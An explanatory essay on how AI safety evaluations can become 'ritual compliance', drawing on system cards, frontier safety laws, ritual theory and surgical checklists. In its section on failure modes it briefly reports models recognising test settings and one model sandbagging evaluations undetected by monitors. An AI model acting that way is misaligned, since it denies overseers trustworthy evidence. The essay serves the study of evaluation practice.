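# Ritual compliance in AI safety evaluation: when checks are carried out faithfully but no longer inform decisions

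## What AI safety evaluations are supposed to do

Ritual compliance means carrying out a required procedure correctly and sincerely when it no longer produces the understanding its designers wanted. In AI safety, the procedure is the safety evaluation, a test meant to show whether an AI model is dangerous enough that its developer should add safeguards, delay its release or withhold it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models run many such tests before a major release and publish results.

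Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of data rather than programming its abilities line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do, including things nobody wanted it to do. The dangers they most often test for are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up everything else.

### From safety framework to system card

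Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025.

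Nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires action, such as stronger safeguards against misuse or tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and it can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. METR found that nine of the frameworks also give conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development.

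What a developer does with its framework is easiest to see in a particular release. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with safeguards that block some kinds of work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went only to people and organisations that Anthropic had vetted. (A successor, which Anthropic announced that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keeps the same arrangement.)

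Much of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the testing before the September launch. Staff tested several snapshots of the model. They included a "helpful-only" version without safeguards because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses scores badly on it whether or not it knows the answer. Some tests ran automatically. Others used red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic ran most tests itself, but METR and other outside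 groups also tested the model.

The developer then compares the evidence with its thresholds, and people with authority over the launch approve it, change it or stop it. Their approval may be needed well before public release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block even internal use of the model.

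The developer publishes a system card with the model, a report that describes its evaluations and their results. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the risk from all its models together. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the part on misaligned models consists largely of eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This part of the report has roughly the form of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

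### The chain of six links

For all this work to make anyone safer, six things have to connect:

1. a described danger: who could do what harm with the model's help;
2. a test: a task on which the model's performance bears on that danger;
3. a result: a score, or an expert's rating;
4. a safety claim: what the developer concludes about the danger;
5. a decision: to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards, delay or withhold it;
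6. a record: the published account, usually the system card.

One of Anthropic's biology tests passes through all six. The danger is a threshold that Anthropic labels CB-1. A model has reached it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic effect. (A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon and a model that could replace the very few specialists able to design them.)

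The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of multiple-choice questions on virology that include images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Human experts scored 0.221 on average, and Anthropic considers it notable when a model matches that score.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the experts' average. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59, and Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, scored 0.55. Gaps this small are uninformative. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and under the old version Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 0.59 to 0.56.

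A single multiple-choice test is too little evidence for a claim about weapons, and Anthropic considered the VCT result alongside others. On two long tasks that involved planning how to acquire a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the cutoff of 0.80. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by synthetic DNA companies, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten. From these results and its other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". It also claimed that, with safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk was low but not negligible.

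Anthropic decided to release Fable 5.1 to everyone behind the same biological safeguards as the previous version, Fable 5. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges with the model as they happen, and a scheme that pays outsiders for finding ways round the protections. Fable 5's safeguards passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. The company could have restricted access instead, as it did earlier in 2026, when it judged that no existing safeguards were enough for its first Mythos-class model and gave access to only a handful of organisations. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

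The record of the VCT result is a few lines and a chart in the system card.

Every step from the VCT score to the launch decision is documented, but it is hard to name a score that would have changed the September launch. Anthropic had already been treating earlier models as if they had reached CB-1, and the safeguards were already running. With a score of 0.50 or 0.65, it would very probably have made the same claim and the same decision. This alone is not a serious failing, because tests on earlier models may have provided the useful evidence, and repeating them can still reveal something unexpected. But it means that a complete record of the steps shows little about how much each one affected the decision.

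In a case from November 2026, an evaluation result led a developer to change its model. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its public release. The testers tried a version with the outer layer of biological classifiers switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. On a test about evading DNA screening, it rarely refused, although earlier models in the same condition had. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the testers reported the behaviour and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. The update restored a second layer of protection, since versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

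### Where ritual compliance sits in the chain

In ritual compliance, people run the test properly and record it, but the result does not affect the decision. The developer may write the same safety claim whatever the result, or make the same decision whatever the claim. An outside reader of the system card would still find a danger, a test, a score, a conclusion and a launch in the expected order, and the staff who did the work would believe in their work.

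A sound test will often confirm what people already planned, so an unchanged decision does not prove that the link between test and decision is broken. The test still informs the decision if some plausible result would have changed the plan. An inconclusive result can also inform a decision. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for its High threshold anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out the danger.

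Someone can also agree with a decision but distrust the link between the evaluation and that decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews system cards at length, agreed that Anthropic's newest model had not reached CB-2 but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have triggered the threshold. This matters more as models approach the threshold. In June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 finding on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

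Several other failures look similar from a distance, and they call for different remedies.

An auditor can detect a skipped test because its result is missing. Skipping a test can also be sensible. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them and the results no longer had much influence on its judgement. It explained this in the system card. Running those tests anyway and publishing the scores would have been closer to ritual compliance than skipping them.

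Ritual compliance, unlike faking a result, can happen without anyone knowingly reporting a false score. An investigator who looks for a liar may therefore find only conscientious staff and accurate numbers, and wrongly conclude that the evaluation worked.

An honest but badly built test fails at an earlier stage, when the danger is translated into a task. For example, the DNA screening test's automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus, so people can reason carefully from its scores and still reach wrong conclusions. The remedy is a better test. But a bad test can turn into ritual compliance if people learn that its scores mean little and keep producing them. Anthropic came close to this when it ran the DNA test on Mythos 5.1 and reported the outcome "for completeness". The case is not ritual compliance because the company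 stated its doubts openly and intends to retire the test.

If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the result is unreliable, even if the test is well designed and the people reading the result are attentive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This problem misleads evaluators about the model, whereas in ritual compliance they may have an accurate score and not use it. The two problems can occur together, for example when a developer has good reason to suspect that its model recognises a test but writes the usual claim anyway.

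### What the law requires

All of this was voluntary until recently, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management that way. As of December 2026, two major laws are in force and two more take effect within weeks.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses whether a model has reached them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the purpose of such requirements as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. In its account, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain powers to check.

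New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

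Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Its signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

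Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and its biology thresholds appear in both that framework and its voluntary policy. The Californian rules require a developer to comply with the framework it has published. As a side effect, any test promised in the framework becomes a legal duty until the developer amends the text, whether or not anyone still learns from the result.

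## How a ritual changes a status without being understood

Anthropologists study rituals, which are actions that people repeat according to rules and that change something when done correctly. For example, a couple who cannot follow the Latin at their wedding are still married afterwards. Most scholars of ritual think that rituals have real effects, although in everyday English the word often means an empty gesture. They want to know why these effects depend so little on whether the performers understand the ritual. Their answers help explain how a list of safety evaluations can keep producing approvals after people have stopped learning from it.

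### Words that perform an act

Someone who smashes a bottle against a ship and says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" is naming the ship, not reporting its name. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performative in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). In his account they are neither true nor false, but they can go wrong, and he divided these failures into misfires and abuses.

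In a misfire, the act does not happen because one of its conditions is not met. The act needs an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, the right people and circumstances, and participants who carry out the procedure correctly and completely. A man who is already married does not marry again by saying "I do", however sincere he is. A bet fails if the race is already over, and the ceremonial opening of a library fails if the key snaps in the lock.

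In what Austin calls an abuse, the act happens even though the person performing it lacks the right thoughts or intentions. Someone who promises without meaning to keep the promise has still promised. Austin thought it morally dangerous to treat promising as an inward act that the words only report, because a cheat could then escape a promise by pleading that the inward act never took place.

So an act of this kind can succeed without sincerity, but it is less clear whether it can succeed without understanding. Austin found it difficult to say whether two parties must understand the words in the same way, and he left the question open.

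### Rules without meaning

Frits Staal, a philosopher who worked on Sanskrit texts, studied much longer performances than Austin did and separated them further from understanding. In *The Science of Ritual* (1982), he worked through the rules for one small part of the Vedic rituals of ancient India, in which priests put firewood on a sacred fire.

One priest sits cross-legged to the west of the fire, facing east with his hands folded. In the simplest version, he recites eleven verses, repeating the first and last so that each is said three times, which makes fifteen. He takes a breath partway through each verse but not at the end, where he replaces the last syllable with a long "o" that runs on into the next verse. A second priest, who stands to the north-west of the altar, may add a stick to the fire only at that moment.

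A priest can obey all these rules without any opinion on why the vowel should be an "o". Staal argued in a 1979 essay that people normally perform rituals this way. "There are no symbolic meanings going through their minds," he wrote of the performers. Evertype's *The study of ritual as an aspect of human religiosity* quotes this passage and disputes it. On his view, people concentrate during the rite on performing it correctly. The meaning comes later, often because somebody teaches it to them, as the University of Alabama's *It Doesn't Matter What I Say* (2014) explains.

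Claims about what performers think during a ritual are hard to test because performers can only describe their thoughts afterwards. The University of Alabama post treats their memories as unreliable for this reason, but that also makes it hard for any performer to prove Staal wrong.

Performers' interpretations of a rite seem to influence how people perform it and how it changes over time, as Poul Andersen pointed out in a review of research on Daoist ritual in Shanghai. Jones (2017), in *The meaninglessness of ritual*, thinks this refines Staal's view without refuting it. If Andersen is right, a procedure that nobody interprets has lost one of the usual sources of change. That may not harm a religious rite, but it would be a serious loss for a safety evaluation, which has to change as the models change.

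### The worshipper and the tourist

The anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw went to Jaipur, India, in 1985 to find out what the acts in Jain temple worship symbolised. Worshippers gave them many different explanations, and some had none. Padmanabh Jaini, a scholar of South Asian religion, suggests some reasons in *Seen worshipping with intent* (1996), his review of their book for Times Higher Education. Jains often worship human beings who have escaped the cycle of death and rebirth and can no longer do anything for them, so the purpose of the worship is not obvious. Jains also have no central authority to enforce one meaning.

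Humphrey and Laidlaw came to think that the variety was a clue to what makes an action a ritual. In *Action*, Laidlaw and Humphrey (2006) give the example of a woman who lifts a small oil lamp towards a statue. Outside a temple, she might be lighting up the statue, offering it the lamp or shedding light on herself, and an observer would need to know her intention to tell which. In the temple, she is performing lamp worship, whatever she is thinking. Shared rules that existed before she arrived determine what her action is, much as the rules of tennis determine what counts as a serve.

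A worshipper's intention matters only when she commits herself to performing the ritual. If she then daydreams, she has still performed it. First Things' *Ritual Theory*, a critique of the two anthropologists' 1994 book, discusses their example of a tourist who accidentally went through the motions of an act of worship. He had not performed it, because he had not made that commitment.

The critic objects that everyday life often works the same way. A paperboy delivers the newspaper even if he is thinking about football. This is a good objection to the claim that ritual is special, but it makes the theory easier to apply to an office, where much work counts as done whatever people were thinking when they did it.

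Some Jain teachers dislike the idea that worship might work automatically. They want worshippers to learn a meaning for each act and to mean it while performing the act, which Laidlaw and Humphrey call "meaning to mean". This is a remedy for something close to ritual compliance, but worshippers learn and rehearse the meanings too, so having the correct meaning in mind can become another requirement of the ritual. A safety team that has to write a rationale for every test could run into the same problem.

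### Acceptance without belief

Roy Rappaport, an anthropologist who lived among the Maring people of New Guinea, was more interested in what rituals do for a community. *Ritual, Time, and Eternity* (Rappaport, 1992) defines a ritual as a more or less fixed sequence of formal acts and words that the performers did not devise. People who perform a ritual are conforming to it, and he thought they would contradict themselves if they rejected it at the same time. By taking part, they show themselves and others that they accept the order the ritual represents.

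Participants need not believe in a ritual for it to bind them. Nobody else can observe their belief, but their acceptance is public and creates an obligation, which they may later break but cannot deny having. Drawing on Austin, Rappaport (1994) wrote in *On the Evolution of Morality and Religion* that a participant's insincerity "does not let him off obligation's hook". Austin had called insincere acts hollow, but Rappaport thought the insincerity irrelevant, even harmless.

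The promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 fit this account well. The companies publicly accepted an obligation to write safety frameworks, whatever their executives privately believed about the dangers, and critics can now hold them to it.

Rappaport also noticed that rituals put sharp breaks into gradual processes. A boy grows up gradually, but a rite makes him a man on a particular day. The Maring, who had no chiefs with the power to give orders, moved between peace and war through ritual cycles that lasted from eight to about twenty years. AI developers face a similar problem, because a model's abilities grow gradually during training and the evidence about them is uncertain, but the company has to decide on a particular day whether to release it.

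His remarks on information bear most directly on evaluations. In the technical sense, information is whatever reduces uncertainty. If a model has a probability *p* of passing a test, the result carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is one bit if a pass and a fail are equally likely, about 0.08 bits if the model has a 99% chance of passing, and nothing at all if it is certain to pass.

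Rappaport reasoned that the less a ritual varies, the less information it carries. He saw this as a source of its power, because something that never varies conveys certainty, which a community can build on. A long run of passes might reassure people at an AI company in the same way, whether the models were safe or no model could fail the test. Still, an evaluation that provides little information on average may be worth running for its rare failures. If a model has a 99% chance of passing, a failure provides more than six bits of information.

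### Where the theories disagree

Staal and Rappaport disagree about whether rituals communicate anything. For Staal a ritual is "pure activity, without meaning or goal". Rappaport thought that rituals carry messages and that the performers are among the most important recipients. Laidlaw and Humphrey are closer to Staal, since they treat a ritual's meanings as something people add in response to it. But they suspect that Rappaport's account of commitment could hold without his view of communication.

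The disagreement affects how much a developer's routine testing is worth. If Rappaport is right about commitment, staff who faithfully run the tests in a safety framework publicly bind the company to it, which has some value even when they learn nothing from the scores. Staal's theory gives no reason to expect that benefit.

In Laidlaw and Humphrey's summary, another anthropologist, Maurice Bloch, argued that formal speech in ritual closes off alternatives, so participants cannot easily dispute one statement and can only reject the whole order. He also showed that the Merina people's circumcision ritual had lent authority to opposite meanings over time, which suggests that a procedure can outlast the reasons people once had for it.

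Not everyone would extend these ideas to an AI company. Thomas Lawson and Robert McCauley, who study religious ritual as a problem in cognitive science, distinguish it from other action by the role of gods or other superhuman agents. Laidlaw and Humphrey instead regard ritual as a quality that many kinds of action can have, and they see little point in arguing about whether a football match is a ritual. Their approach seems better suited to safety evaluations, and scholars of organisations have already described audits as rituals. It is more useful to ask how far an evaluation can count as done regardless of what anyone thought about it than to ask whether it is a ritual.

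### How children copy

Experiments by the psychologists Cristine Legare, Patricia Herrmann, Jennifer Clegg and colleagues examined one way people come to treat a procedure as fixed. Young children watched an adult carry out a sequence of actions with simple objects. The researchers presented the sequence to some children as a convention, the way everyone does it, and to others as a way of getting a particular result. Children who were told it was a convention copied it more exactly, while the others adapted it more freely.

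Managers who tell new staff that a test is "what we always run before a launch" may therefore get faithful execution and few suggestions for improvement. This is only an extrapolation from small children, who lack the training and incentives of laboratory professionals. Someone who copies a test exactly may also understand it, and evaluators often have good reason to repeat a test exactly, because otherwise nobody could compare two models' scores.

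### Three functions of a procedure

A procedure can fail in one way and succeed in another, and a distinction from September 2026 makes it easier to say which. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, ask why people care how someone produced a text as well as what it contains. They identify three functions:

- *evidentiary*: the work shows outsiders something they could not otherwise see, such as what a student knows;
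- *formative*: the work builds skill or understanding in the person who does it;
- *constitutive*: the work helps to give the result its status, as when a will is valid only if somebody made it in the legally required way.

A written judgment can serve three purposes. It is evidence that the judge considered the arguments, writing it makes the judge think harder, and it has authority because it came out of an authorised process. People can rely on it for different purposes without agreeing on which matters most.

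The same is true of the evaluations before a model release. They give outsiders evidence about the model, teach the staff what it can do, and change its status. The model is a candidate until staff have completed the evaluations and someone with authority has signed, at which point it is cleared. Engineers may then deploy it, the sales team may sell it, and lawyers may argue that the company has followed its framework, all without needing to know any of the scores.

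Suppose that staff run every test properly but nobody thinks about the results. The formative function has failed. The evidentiary function partly survives, because the published scores are accurate and an outsider may learn from them. The constitutive function is unaffected, and the candidate becomes a cleared model just as it would if everyone had studied the results. In Austin's terms, nothing has misfired, and there may not even be an abuse, because the person who signs may sincerely believe that the model is safe.

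### When AI writes the text

AI can now produce a text without the human work that used to go into it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this decoupling, although researchers who study organisations use that word for a gap between what people do and the rule or purpose behind it. One of Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's examples is AI software that writes up doctors' notes. The notes may be accurate, but writing them used to make trainee doctors pull scattered facts together and commit to an assessment.

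A developer that let a model draft its system card would run a similar risk. Its staff could publish two hundred accurate pages without having worked out for themselves how the results fit together. Readers would lose something too, because the card would no longer be evidence that anyone had thought it through. In fact they lose some of that evidence as soon as AI can write such a document, since they cannot tell whether a developer has used it. (AI agents that run the tests as well raise further problems.)

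A model might still count as cleared if no person wrote any of its system card, provided that a person with authority approved the release. When Barack Obama was abroad in 2011, he authorised a machine to sign legislation for him. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president could delegate the act of signing a bill but not the decision to sign it. Whether the same reasoning applies to a model's release depends on the company's rules and the law.

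Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect institutions that try to repair such losses to concentrate on the evidentiary function. Teachers, employers and judges notice at once when they can no longer rely on a text, and they have the power to demand something else. The loss of skill and understanding is slower and falls mostly on the people doing the work. A school that replaces essays with oral exams will find out what its students know, but the students will get less practice building written arguments.

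The two researchers predict this from people's incentives and illustrate it with examples, but they do not measure it. It seems plausible for AI safety. A regulator who distrusts a system card can ask for the raw results or have someone else repeat the tests. Either would give the regulator better evidence, but the developer's own staff might understand the model no better than before.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also describe how, once it becomes too difficult to check whether people did the thinking, an institution may give up, decide that the thinking was never necessary, and judge only the document.

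### Weddings, umpires and false claims

An obvious objection to comparing a safety evaluation with a wedding is that an evaluation makes a claim about the world that could turn out to be false, while a wedding does not. If a developer concludes that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon, and it can, the conclusion is wrong even if staff followed the procedure carefully.

Austin's verdictives offer a better comparison. These are utterances that deliver a finding, whether official, like a jury's or an umpire's, or unofficial, like an estimate. When a cricket umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out even if the umpire made a mistake, because the decision is final. But the umpire is supposed to get it right. As Austin put it, "the whole point of the procedure in a way is to be correct". By the end of his lectures, he had abandoned any strict division between utterances that state facts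 and utterances that perform acts, and accepted that a single utterance could do both.

A release approval states a finding, such as "The risk is low", and grants a permission, such as "We may release this model". Only the finding can be false, though the permission can be unwise. Austin drew a similar line between a judge's verdict, "It is yours", and the decision "You shall have it". The theories of ritual explain how people can grant the permission correctly and with full effect even when the finding is weak or nobody has examined it, but they cannot explain what makes the finding true.

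Priests at the Vedic fire only have to perform the rite correctly, while evaluators have to run their tests correctly and also reach a true conclusion. In ritual compliance, people still run the tests conscientiously but forget that the conclusion must also be true, so they can honestly report that they did everything right.

Wrongly clearing a model is more like acquitting a murderer than wrongly giving a batsman out. The batsman is out for every purpose that matters in the match, even if the umpire made a mistake. An acquitted murderer is not guilty in law but has still killed someone. Similarly, a model that a company wrongly clears keeps its dangerous abilities, and someone may use them.

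Events may eventually expose a false finding, but developers cannot count on this soon. Catastrophic misuse is rare, and it may not occur for reasons unrelated to the evaluation, such as nobody capable of it having tried. A wrongly cleared model could therefore look like a safe one for years. Meanwhile, people who know only its status may assume that somebody has found it to be safe.

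## Which procedures work without understanding and which do not

People sometimes get the full benefit of a procedure without understanding it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that much of our species' success depends on this. If it were also true of safety evaluations, a developer could keep running inherited tests after everyone who knew their purpose had left, and ritual compliance would do no harm.

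### Manioc and maize

Some varieties of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root, contain a toxic amount of cyanide. The magazine Nautilus describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe over several days. The process includes scraping, grating and boiling, and ends with leaving a mixture of fibre and starch to stand for a few days. The women who do this work know nothing about the chemistry, but when the researcher Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage, they found that it dropped every time.

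University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces a passage in which Henrich imagines a mother who finds by experimenting that a shorter process also removes the bitter taste and saves hours of work. Years or decades later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning. Henrich calls the traditional steps "causally opaque", meaning that nobody can readily infer what each one does or how much it matters, so a cook does better to follow the tradition than to rely on her own reasoning.

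Henrich (2023) gives a second example in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that people could not otherwise get from the maize, and so prevents pellagra, a severe deficiency disease. Cooks told interviewers that the ash was just their custom and was not necessary.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans act on faith. The laborious early steps obviously help, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The final wait takes time but hardly any effort, and when they asked Dufour about it, she replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture people prefer. They concede that people may have acquired the taste by growing up with the practice. Whatever the cooks' reason for waiting, the wait removes the last of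 the cyanide.

A reader of Mercier and Morin's post added a case from the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but the tradition had worked so well that nobody had heard of a poisoning, and people no longer had any evidence of why they needed it. Then the harvest failed and the government paid record prices for processed cassava. Farmers who had sold all of theirs came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the fields.

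Copying a technique without knowing why it works is also fragile because it succeeds only while the situation stays the same, as *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out. Someone who has to adapt the technique to new materials or a new task will often need to know why it worked.

### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment on whether people can improve a device without understanding it. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight that slid along each spoke, and let it roll down a one-metre track. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, since closer weights make it easier to spin, and on its balance, since weights that put it slightly off balance can give it a better start.

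French students worked on the wheel in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to find the fastest setting. All but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two settings and speeds. Students earned more if their own wheel and the next student's wheel ran fast. Afterwards the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster.

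Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, as the first students scored 4.6 out of 10 on the test and the fifth scored 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of settings and ended up understanding that factor better and the other one worse. Writing down incomplete reasons for a procedure can therefore mislead the people who take it over.

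Morin objected, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students had not tinkered at random and had avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part. Later research on the Hadza, one of the last foraging populations, examined what hunters understand about the design and mechanics of their bows. According to *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary in the journal Current Biology, the results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding, which is a much weaker claim than that it can evolve without any.

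Even on the most generous interpretation, the result of the wheel experiment depends on timing the wheel. Each student learned within a minute how fast it had gone, so the group could keep the good settings whatever anyone believed about them. A developer whose evaluation misses a dangerous ability gets no such feedback.

### Protective and information-producing steps

Leaving manioc to stand is a protective step, which lowers risk as soon as someone carries it out. Measuring the cyanide in the bread would be an information-producing step, which lowers risk only through what people conclude from the result and then do. The measurement would not remove any cyanide, so it would help only if the cook realised that a high reading meant danger and then threw the bread away or processed it for longer.

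Only steps that protect directly can work when people follow them by rote. Manioc left to stand loses its cyanide through chemistry, whatever the cook believes. Measuring the cyanide makes the manioc safer only if someone interprets the result and acts on it.

A rule written in advance is only an apparent exception. A technician who knows nothing about virology could apply a developer's rule such as "if the model scores above 0.8, switch on the classifiers", but somebody had to understand the test to write it. The rule will also go wrong if the meaning of the scores changes. This can happen quickly, as when an update to Anthropic's virology test reversed the ranking of two models.

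A plausible checklist for releasing an AI model would contain both kinds of step:

| Item | Kind | What happens if staff do it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the classifiers that screen for biological misuse | Protective | The classifiers still block dangerous requests |
| Limit which employees can copy the model | Protective | The model is still harder to steal |
| Run the virology questions | Information-producing | A score goes into the system card and nothing else changes |
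| Have experts work through weapons scenarios with the model | Information-producing | The developer has a set of ratings, but nobody follows up the surprises |
| Review logs of how the model behaved in internal use | Information-producing | Warning signs stay in the logs |
| Release the model to a few vetted organisations first | Mixed | Fewer people can misuse it, but the developer learns nothing from how they use it |

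The last item is mixed because a small release limits the damage and lets the developer see what goes wrong. Staff who treat it as a formality get only the first benefit and may not notice they are missing the second.

Protective steps also depend on someone finding out whether they work. SecureBio discovered GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals only because it tested the model with the outer classifiers off. Staff could have faithfully switched those classifiers on for every release without noticing the problem.

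### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery is a useful test case because surgeons use a checklist that mixes steps that work without understanding with steps that do not, and hospitals record deaths. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

Some items on a surgical checklist make sure that someone has taken a protective step, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the operation. Others produce information that someone has to act on. Counting the sponges at the end helps only if the surgeon looks for any that are missing, and a warning about heavy blood loss helps only if somebody prepares for it.

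*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients from before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. The hospitals were in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11% to 7%.

These are large effects, but the study had no control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The researchers had also told each hospital about its weaknesses before it began using the checklist. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but teams without an observer knew about the study too. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues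 (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, add that five of the eight hospitals showed no significant improvement individually, and that the initial death and complication rates were higher than those reported in American hospitals.

The figures for individual hospitals are more revealing than the averages. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. Wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, and complications of all kinds from 21.4% to 5.5%. The study tracked six safety measures, and staff at this hospital did not complete all six for any patient, before or after adopting the checklist. Proper use of antibiotics seems to account for most of the improvement there.

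At a hospital in a rich country, staff completed all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication could explain the fall, because the checklist also required introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure. Staff could also have taken more care because they were being observed, or the fall could have been due to chance.

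Across all eight hospitals, wound infections fell by 2.8 percentage points, and the share of patients with any complication fell by 4 points. Some patients had more than one complication, so these figures don't show that antibiotics produced 70% of the benefit. Still, a good part of the most famous result in favour of checklists may have come from antibiotics, which work whether or not staff are thinking about them.

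### Ontario and the replies

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. After June 2010, hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

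The result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a slight increase, so it does not show that the checklist was useless. But it is hard to reconcile with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

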